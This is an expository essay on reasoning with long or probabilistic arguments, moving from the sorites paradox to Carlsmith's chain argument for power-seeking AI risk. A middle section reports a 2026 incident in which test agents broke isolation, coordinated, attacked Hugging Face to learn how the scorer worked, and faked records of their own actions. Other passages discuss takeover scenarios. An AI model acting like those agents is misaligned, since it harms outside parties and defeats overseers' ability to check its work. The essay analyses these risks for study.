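The same treatment may not work for the sorites, because it isn't obvious what the person in doubt is uncertain about. The writer could look up the matters he doubts, but someone who has counted the grains in a pile and measured its height may still hesitate to call it a heap.

Edgington's theory of vagueness gives each sentence a verity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the sentence is to being clearly true. Verities follow the rules of probability but do not measure uncertainty. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. Keefe (2021) explains and criticises the theory in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*.

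Suppose that the verity of "*n* grains make a heap" falls by 0.0001 with each grain we remove, from 1 for 10,000 grains to 0 for none. (A realistic fall would be less even.) Then the claim that 5,000 grains make a heap has verity 0.5, and the claim that 4,999 do has verity 0.4999. If we decided to count 4,999 grains as a heap, we would have to count 5,000 as one too, so the claim that both are heaps has verity 0.4999 × 1 = 0.4999. The claim that 5,000 grains make a heap and 4,999 do not therefore has verity 0.5 − 0.4999 = 0.0001. The step premise is the negation of this claim, so the premise has verity 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999.

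The other steps have the same verity, 0.0001 short of 1. Adams's theorem holds for verities as well as for probabilities, so 10,000 such steps can leave the conclusion with a verity of 0. Edgington can therefore say that each step looks true because it very nearly is. Decock and Douven (2017) remark that she does not say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to fill the gap by deriving verities from the way our concepts relate to one another.

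Keefe objects that we can replace all the steps with one general premise, that taking a grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. The argument then has only two premises, and the general one seems as true as the steps did. But its verity is 0 in Edgington's theory, so being nearly true can't explain why it seems true. The preface paradox, by contrast, has no plausible short version, because the writer isn't at all convinced that everything in his book is true.

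Edgington replies that the long version is the basic one, and that we understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe doubts that we form our beliefs in this order. In her example, each man in a row is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before. She has never thought about the 237th man, but she believes that if he is tall then so is the next man, because a hundredth of an inch is too little to make the difference. That reason supports the general premise directly.

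She also argues that verities do not help us decide what to infer. A writer can tell by introspection roughly how confident he is of a single statement and of his whole book. But a complex sentence can seem true and have a verity of 0, as the general premise of the sorites does. So before reasoning from a complex sentence, we would have to calculate its verity from its parts, and we often don't know enough about them.

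Other theorists give a general claim the same degree of truth as its least true instance, which makes the general premise nearly true. But then one true premise and one nearly true premise lead to a completely false conclusion. Some of these theorists answer that the argument is invalid, because they count an argument as valid only if its conclusion can never be less true than its least true premise. That standard also makes it invalid to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and few people would give up such a basic inference to avoid a paradox about heaps. For example, if A is true to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.2, the usual rule gives "if A then B" a degree of 0.7, so the conclusion is less true than either premise.

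Keefe's objections make it doubtful that vagueness itself comes in degrees of this kind, but they do not affect the advice to be slightly less than certain of every step. She points out that this advice is compatible with any theory of vagueness.

The short version also shows that counting premises can be a poor measure of an argument's length. It has two premises, but we must use the second one 10,000 times to reach the conclusion. Someone who is 99.99% confident that taking a grain from a particular pile leaves a heap can't be equally confident that it always does, unless she has a good reason that covers all the piles at once. The idea that one grain is too little to matter looks like such a reason, but the paradox shows it can't be right in every case.

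### Where the flaw is

If 10,000 grains make a heap and 0 grains do not, it seems the flaw must lie somewhere in the steps. Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, explains why the natural reply, that "heap" has no sharp boundary and so heaps end at no particular step, leads back to the paradox. He imagines a large shadow with a blurred edge and a line across it marked in centimetres. It seems that no mark in light can be next to a mark in shadow. But in classical logic this is equivalent to the claim that if a mark is in light, so is its neighbour, which is a sorites premise. So anyone who keeps classical logic and denies there is a cut-off has to accept every step.

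Epistemicists accept that there is a sharp cut-off and say that we cannot know where it is. Suppose any reasonable person would put the smallest heap between 21 and 100 grains. According to an epistemicist, one number in that range, perhaps 43, is the right one. The step from 43 grains to 42 is then false, and the other 9,999 steps are true. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, holds that speakers' use of the word fixes the boundary, but that we can't know all the facts about its use or how they determine the boundary. If he is right, our doubts about the steps are ordinary uncertainty about an unknown fact, just as in a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters of epistemicism admit it is intuitively implausible.

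Supervaluationists such as Keefe think there is no hidden fact of this kind. They consider all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In our illustration, each acceptable way of making "heap" precise puts the smallest heap at some number of grains from 21 to 100. Whichever number we choose, one step fails, so the general premise is false. But a different step fails each time, so no step is definitely false. The step from 43 grains to 42, for example, fails if we put the smallest heap at 43 and holds otherwise, so it is neither true nor false.

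Epistemicists and supervaluationists agree that not all the steps are true, but they disagree about whether there is an answer to which one is at fault. Epistemicists think there is an answer that nobody can discover, while supervaluationists think that even someone who knew everything about grains and English could not name the faulty step, because the question has no answer. Edgington would not look for a single faulty step either, because in her theory many steps each fall slightly short of clear truth.

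Supervaluationism also has an odd consequence, which is that it is true that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but not true of any particular number. Keefe accepts this because she thinks the theory as a whole does better than its rivals. Zeno's argument had a false premise, which mathematicians found after people had already rejected his conclusion. The sorites may have no particular false premise to find, but whichever theory is right, the Moorean reversal still shows that the premises are not all true.

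### Doubting a proof because it is long

We know that the conclusion of the sorites is false, so our doubts about its premises must add up to at least 1. With most long arguments, we don't know beforehand that the conclusion is false, but the number of premises can still be a reason for doubt. If a valid argument has 40 essential premises and a reader is 95% confident of each, her doubts add up to 2. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum level of confidence in its conclusion, even if she can't find fault with any premise and had no opinion about the conclusion beforehand.

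But she can't infer that the conclusion is false. It may be true for some other reason, and if the premises tend to be true or false together, she may be entitled to believe nearly all of the argument. To know how far to trust it, she has to consider how the premises depend on one another. Someone who wants to persuade her could look for a shorter argument, or for evidence that would make some of the premises unnecessary.

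The length of a proof can be a reason to doubt its conclusion even when the premises are certain. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn, quoted by Cox, observed that after "a long and complicated deduction by mathematics or logic" we can scarcely feel as certain of the result as of the premises. We can apply Adams's theorem here by treating the claim that each line follows from earlier ones as a further premise. If a proof has 1,000 lines and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake, the doubts add up to 1. A reader who accepts every axiom but has not checked the lines can reasonably be less than certain of the conclusion.

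## What a chain of probable steps establishes

The separate probabilities of a valid argument's premises only set limits on the probability that they are all true. In a probabilistic chain, each step's probability is calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, so multiplying the probabilities gives the exact probability that every step holds.

Take the AI argument with the invented figures of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and imagine 100 equally likely futures. People build advanced AI in 80 of them. It is misaligned in half of those, which leaves 40, and it causes a catastrophe in half of the 40, which leaves 20. At each step we keep a fraction of what the previous step left. For two steps, A and B, this gives the chain rule:

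P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For a third step we multiply again, by the probability of that step given A and B, and so on.

The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon, but a wet morning raises the chance of a wet afternoon to 0.7. Then the chance that both are wet is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 would give 0.09, less than half the right answer.

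### Other ways for the conclusion to come true

In the 20 futures at the end of the chain, misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. If we are interested in a wider conclusion, such as that AI of any kind will cause a catastrophe, some of the other 80 futures may count too. A perfectly obedient system could help a dictator to start a war, for example. Provided that the conclusion C must be true if all the steps hold, its probability has two parts:

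P(C) = P(all the steps hold) + P(some step fails) × P(C given that some step fails)

As with a valid argument, the second part cannot be negative, so the product of the steps' probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. If AI causes a catastrophe in 5% of the futures where at least one step fails, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

A chain of probable steps sets a bound on what a person can consistently believe, given the probabilities she assigns to the steps. If those probabilities are too high, the bound is too, and the real danger may be far smaller.

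### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith's six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he gives each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The two right-hand columns below follow from his figures by the chain rule.

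| Premise | Credence | Chain holds this far | Chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 0.65 | 65% | 35% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 0.80 | 52% | 13% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 0.40 | 20.8% | 31.2% |
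| 4. Some APS systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 0.65 | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 0.95 | 5.1% | 0.3% |

So the whole chain has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

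His doubts about the premises differ in kind. Premise 1 is a forecast of technical progress, based on other investigations and his own opinion. He doubts premise 2 because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to need a planner. On premise 3, he expects developers to find it hard to control the objectives of a system selected for its visible behaviour. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and a company that sells a dangerous system would fear regulators and lawsuits. He doubts premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He admits that he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

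Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound, because an AI system might take power even if one of his premises is false. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't qualify as APS might seek power anyway. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for these cases. Since at least one premise is false in the other 95% of futures, he is giving AI only a 1% or 2% chance of taking power in those futures. This fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false. Even 7% is a lower bound on the probability that AI of any kind will cause a catastrophe, because it covers only AI systems that seek power and leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

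He asks readers not to rely on the numbers. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, a year after he made the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small increases across several premises can produce a change of that size. If we raise the first five figures by about 15% each, to 0.75, 0.92, 0.46, 0.75 and 0.46, the product doubles to just over 10%.

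### A false conclusion without a mistake

If people are still in charge of the world in 2070, at least one of the six premises will have turned out false. That won't show that Carlsmith made a mistake, because his original figures made it the likely outcome. The table also shows that he thought the first false premise would probably be premise 1 or premise 3. Zeno's false premise, by contrast, was already an error when he argued from it.

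The outcome would still be some evidence about the estimate. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% gave a safe outcome a probability of 0.95, while someone who put it at 90% gave it only 0.10. A safe outcome would therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Between 5% and 10%, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a safe outcome would hardly help us choose. Carlsmith picked 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should live to see whether his claims come true, but they will not learn from the outcome whether his first estimate was better than his second.

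The closer a chain's stated probability is to 1, the more it resembles a proof. If someone gives each of six steps a probability of 0.99, the product is about 94%, which leaves a safe outcome about a one-in-seventeen chance. If the outcome were safe, she would have good reason to think that some of her figures were wrong. Zeno's argument is the extreme case, since he allowed no chance that Achilles would catch the tortoise.

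### Knocking out a step

Critics can attack a step in two ways, with different effects on the conclusion. The first is to show that the step is false. If engineers found a cheap and reliable way to stop APS systems seeking power, premise 3 would be false and the product of the probabilities would drop to zero, but credence in the conclusion should fall only to the probability of catastrophe by the remaining routes. Carlsmith puts that at a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI, though somebody who worries about dictators might put it much higher.

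More often, critics show only that the reasons given for a step are bad. Suppose someone would have given premise 3 a credence of 0.2 before reading Carlsmith, and then discovers that the reasons that moved her to 0.4 were confused. She should go back to 0.2, which makes her product 2.6% if she accepts the rest of his figures. This flaw in the argument gives her good reason to halve her credence in the conclusion, but no reason to call the conclusion false.

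Once people found the faulty premise in the Achilles argument, they had no reason left to believe its conclusion, but a reader who refutes a step in the AI argument still has all her other evidence about AI, for and against.

### What the Hugging Face attack changed

Because the steps are separate claims, evidence can bear on one without bearing on the others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, for example that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power. Readers can then examine the evidence for each claim.

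An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what a chain of probable steps establishes. OpenAI was running its AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each test requires an agent to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tests were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI invited outside investigators to find out what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

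The agents had already found a way to generate the flag for any test, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never implemented the check. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained small-scale fakes.

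The message counts come from a copy of the message board itself, but the conclusions about motives are less secure. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and only six days at OpenAI, so they handed much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

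Carlsmith had described events like this in advance and called them warning shots. His examples included AI agents that break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources or tamper with their own rewards. He thought such behaviour should worry people a great deal. But he also expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and this gave him a reason to doubt premise 4, since people might respond in time. For him, then, how people respond to a warning shot matters more than the fact that one has occurred. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Carlsmith listed several reasons why responses may fall short. Developers may train a system to avoid only the lies they would detect, rather than to avoid lying altogether. More capable systems will be better at predicting which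 misbehaviour people will notice, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. And less cautious companies may carry on regardless.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much graver view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, typically a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. Here hundreds of agents worked together on long projects, and some risked failing their own tests so that the others could learn. She thinks that within another six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could plausibly grow from there. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem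 Of The HuggingFace Hack*, considers the incident "exactly what has been predicted". But a commenter on Cotra's essay suggests, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so.

The commenter's description is compatible with premise 4. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any task, and breaking into another company to pass a test is a small example. The description does suggest that the agents were pursuing little beyond a passing score. Cotra herself says that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to carry out a long-term plan. A break-in at one company also falls far short of a trillion dollars of damage.

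Bayes' theorem shows what the disagreement is about. Premise 4 has a credence on the assumption that premises 1 to 3 are true, so we have to ask how probable such an incident was in a world where APS systems are hard to align and tempting to use anyway. In particular, the incident may be good evidence that alignment is hard, but that belongs under premise 3, and we must not count it again under premise 4. Here are two sets of invented figures:

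| | Chance of such an incident if premise 4 is true | Chance if premise 4 is false | New credence in premise 4 | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected warning shots in any case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 5.3% |
| Expected them mainly before a disaster | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 6.7% |

Even a reader who became certain of premise 4, replacing 0.65 with 1 and leaving the other five figures alone, would get a product of only 7.9%. Evidence about a single step can reduce the product to zero, but it can't raise the product by more than a factor of 1 divided by the step's old probability. If Cotra's alarm is justified, the incident must also be evidence about other steps, such as how hard alignment is or whether people could regain control. Her story of a hidden operation that spreads through a company and eventually lets AI systems seize power is largely about premise 5.

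### What a sceptic commits herself to

In one respect a chain constrains its critics just as a valid argument does. Suppose a sceptic's credence in an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 is 0.1%. The product is a lower bound on that credence, so her own figures for the six premises must multiply to 0.1% or less. If they are all equal, each is at most about 0.32, the sixth root of 0.001. The corresponding average of Carlsmith's figures is about 0.61. The figures don't have to be equal, and three sceptics could reach 0.1% like this:

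| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (5.1%) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Doubts everything | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Thinks alignment will be easy | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.0078 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Thinks people will keep control | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.95 |

None of these positions is inconsistent, but each commits the sceptic to a belief she may not have noticed. The sceptic who thinks alignment will be easy has to be more than 99% sure that premise 3 is false, even in a world where people can build APS systems and badly want to. The sceptic who doubts every premise has figures that look modest, but she has to believe that permanently losing power to machines would probably not be a catastrophe. If she finds that absurd and raises premise 6 to 0.95, she has to halve another of her figures to keep the same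 overall probability.

She should also raise her estimate if the early premises come true. Suppose she gives all six premises 0.32, and the first two then come true. She set the other four figures on the assumption that they would, so she has no reason to lower those figures unless she has learned something else. Her product rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A sceptic who stays at 0.1% as the early premises come true needs new reasons to doubt the later ones.

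A spectator who has seen Achilles overtake the tortoise can reject Zeno's argument without saying which premise is false. A sceptic can likewise say that some of the figures are too high without saying which, but she has only her judgement that catastrophe is very improbable. If she can't defend that judgement, an opponent who finds the steps plausible has no reason to share it. She may also suspect that the argument contains an unnoticed mistake, but her credence in the catastrophe must still be at least as high as the product of the probabilities she gives the six steps. So she needs to give her opponent either an account of the steps or independent grounds for her low figure.

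The bound does not constrain a pessimist in the same way. Someone whose credence in catastrophe is 50% can assign 1% to Carlsmith's chain and the rest to other routes. She then has to explain those routes, and she can't cite his argument as her main reason.

### The charge of equivocation

Some writers state the case about AI as a deduction, and then a single flaw seems to be enough to defeat it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they regard as the standard argument:

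1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles, with intelligence on one and goals on the other. According to the thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal, so a brilliant system might care only about making paperclips.

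Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. An argument whose terms change meaning in this way is invalid. For example, all banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, but it does not follow that the Thames has two things that lend money. They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, so a superintelligent system is one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end.

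They then try each meaning in both premises. If intelligence is general, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals, and a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange thing to live for. A system that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do the same. If intelligence is instrumental, it is hard to see why humans would lose control. Programs that play chess or Go far better than any human have no information about the world beyond the board. From these two results, they conclude that the standard argument is unsound, though they accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage.

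Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has made the standard argument himself, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but argues that it could only judge another goal by the standard of its present one. A system whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible would judge a switch to nature conservation by whether it would lead to more paperclips, which it nearly always would not. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI system threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal.

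Müller and Cannon also ask why a system that plays Go could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but never consider that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider the thought and reject it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and intelligent systems are good at rejecting falsehoods. He acknowledges that his answer assumes there is no objective moral truth that would motivate the system regardless of its goals, and he doesn't claim to have settled whether that assumption is correct.

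His reply protects the orthogonality thesis partly by definition. If the paperclip system did convert to conservation for the sake of some higher value, he would say its goal had never been paperclips. That may be right, but we would still need to know whether the systems people actually build will have fixed goals of this kind, and we cannot learn that from a definition. Häggström's own conclusions are about frequency. He thinks superintelligent systems would sometimes reflect on their final goals, though it is unclear how often, and would rarely or never change them.

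So the two sides disagree about a step that the two-premise argument leaves out. The step is that a superintelligent system with a harmful goal would keep that goal. Müller and Cannon are right that the deduction doesn't go through without something like it. A proof would fail until someone established the step, but in a probabilistic argument we can add it and let a reader give it a credence. If she gives it 0.5, the product of her credences is half what it would be if she were certain of it.

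The conclusion that AI "poses an existential risk" also doesn't specify how large the risk is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people overestimate the chance of hostile AI because they move from the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together in theory to a much stronger claim. If the second premise is only that harmful goals are possible, the argument can prove at most that a catastrophe is possible. Few sceptics would deny that, and those who put the chance at one in a million can accept it. Reaching a figure like 5% requires premises about what is likely, and with those the argument is again a chain of probable steps.

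### An argument against making AI safe

In *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now she will break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so you shouldn't give her the chalk. They argue that AI is in the same position:

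- Certain Failure: a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is sure to occur.
- Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- Common Decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.
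- Therefore, we shouldn't provide safety measures for AI.

The argument is presented as a paradox, so anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to reject a premise, and the possible replies are classified by which one they reject. Optimists reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators reject Getting Worse because we might limit the damage, as a net under a climber would. Holists object that the first failure is not the only one that matters.

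Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply to the optimists that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that safety requires ever greater precision, whereas a powerful system can do harm almost at random. Efforts to mitigate harm face the same difficulties, because undoing damage takes far more skill than causing it.

The holists' best example concerns a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be bigger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne class this as a challenge to Comparison, but it seems to count against Getting Worse, because saving the village makes the first attack worse and the world better. They reply that we can't be sure the later attacks will happen regardless of whether we save the village, because losing it might lead the town to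 improve its defences.

That reply depends on probabilities, and so does the whole argument once we stop treating failure as certain. Suppose a failure today would do 10 units of damage, and a failure of a later, more powerful system would do 30. If a failure is certain either way, the safety measure triples the damage. But if the measure cuts the chance of any failure to one in five, the expected damage is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would say that the later damage could be far greater than 30, perhaps without limit. If it were 1,000, the chance of failure would have to be below 1% for the expected damage to be less than 10. So judging whether the conclusion is true requires estimating how fast the danger grows and how good the safety measures are.

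A reader who is 90% confident that safety work does more good than harm can give a credence of at most 0.1 to all four premises being true together. If she is certain of three, she can give the fourth at most 0.1. If she spreads her doubt evenly, she can give each about 0.56 and so think each more likely true than false. Her position is like that of the sceptic about Carlsmith's chain, and she too has to defend her initial confidence.

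She needs a reason that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument doesn't undermine. It isn't enough that safety measures have prevented many accidents, because they argue that preventing accidents is how the measures do harm, by postponing the first disaster until AI is more powerful. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI Safety* supplies a reason when he objects that the main safety measure people propose is to pause or halt AI development. Stopping development doesn't help AI become more powerful, just as stopping doesn't help a climber get higher, so Comparison is false for that measure.

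## How dividing an argument into stages can bias the result

The chain rule is exact, but the probabilities people put into it are guesses, and some kinds of bad guess are common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to warn about AI, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that then happen. He thinks the errors are so hard to avoid that nobody should use the method.

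His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that presents Yudkowsky's view, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

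By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied that he had at most a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Arbital concedes that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was assuming that, after surviving four stages, he would still have at most an even chance at each remaining one.

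### Learning from the earlier stages

Each figure in a chain has to assume that the earlier stages went the way the chain requires. This matters because a success usually tells us something about the candidate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong, in which case he will pass any stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he is weak and will pass any stage with probability 0.4. (These figures are invented.) His chance of passing the first stage is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. But each win makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances improve as he goes along:

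| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking earlier wins into account | 45% | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 5.7% |
| Ignoring them | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0.8% |

A forecaster who ignores what earlier wins suggest about the candidate's strength gets a total probability about seven times too low. After four wins, the candidate is probably strong and has a 64% chance of passing the last two stages, whereas the lower row implies 20%. The correct total is still small, so the forecaster can be right that the candidate will probably lose while badly underestimating his chances if he keeps winning.

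Silver knew that the probabilities should be conditional, but Arbital suggests that knowing this is not enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes our minds much less than watching him do it. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also attributes the error to ignoring dependence between the stages. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* adds that every candidate faces difficulties, which suggests a check. If we gave each of 17 candidates a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, their probabilities of being nominated would add up to 17/64, or about 27%, although the party was almost certain to nominate somebody.

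### Stages that can be skipped

A chain of stages also gives too low a probability if the outcome can happen without one of them. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to get through the stage Silver called the endgame.

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning a majority of the delegates, and a 30% chance of winning a convention fight if he falls short. His chance of the nomination is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. A forecaster who treats the fight as a required stage will multiply 0.7 by 0.3 and get 0.21. She could avoid this error and still use a chain by estimating how likely he is to be nominated once he has a majority, but calling that stage the "endgame" encourages her to imagine a fight.

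### Avoiding extreme probabilities

People are reluctant to say that something is 98% likely, and reading about overconfidence may make them more so. Arbital points out that the market's 75% in late March required figures such as 80% for Trump getting enough delegates and 90% for him then getting through the convention. Without the market, a forecaster who said 90% might have been told that things people are 90% sure of happen less than 90% of the time.

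In a single estimate, this caution does little harm. In a long chain it compounds. Suppose every step really has a probability of 0.95, and a cautious reader gives each one 0.8:

| Number of steps | Correct product | Cautious reader's product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |

The number of steps in an argument depends partly on how we choose to divide it. If a reader gives a step a probability of 0.7 and we split it into two equally likely halves, she should give each half about 0.84. If she instead gives each half 0.7, because that still seems about right, her estimate for the whole step falls to 0.49 only because we split it. A sceptic who wants a low estimate therefore has a motive to keep splitting steps.

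But caution doesn't always lower the result. A cautious reader moves every estimate towards the middle, which raises the low ones. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 0.9 and a third has 0.01, so that the true product is about 0.8%. A reader who softens these to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 6.4%, about eight times the true figure. So the third part of Yudkowsky's charge applies to chains whose steps are nearly all very probable. People disagree about whether the steps of the AI argument are like that.

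### Listing ways for something to happen

The same mistakes can push a probability up. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives the example of humanity trying to survive the next hundred years with superintelligent AI, which means surviving 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about a year such as 2093 might settle on a 99% chance of surviving it. Using that figure for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, because 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37. Harms means this as a warning against picking a modest-looking figure for each stage. In this case the figure makes catastrophe look likely because each stage is a year that humanity has to survive.

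Any chain can be reversed in this way. An outcome that needs every step to hold fails if any step fails, so a list of steps towards catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid it. Likewise, if catastrophe can happen in several ways, avoiding it requires avoiding all of them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the error that results from listing too many alternatives. If there are ten independent ways for something to go wrong and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is just under 10%. A reader who is unwilling to assign less than 10% to any of them will get at least 65%.

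She will also get too high a figure if she treats alternatives that tend to occur together as independent. At the extreme, if ten dangers of 10% each all have the same cause, the total is only 10%. *P(doom|AGI) is high* argues that people should reason about AI risk mainly in terms of alternatives, because once AI is powerful enough, every loophole that could lead to disaster has to be closed. That may be true, but the number of loopholes doesn't determine the risk, because developers who had closed nine would probably be good at closing a tenth.

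Psychologists have tested what happens when people judge alternatives separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so that a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. They called this support theory. A description A has some amount of support, s(A), which depends on the evidence that comes to mind, and a person who compares A with its alternative B judges its probability to be

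s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If we unpack A into the exclusive alternatives A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

So mentioning the alternatives can only increase the support for A, and judging each one separately can increase it further.

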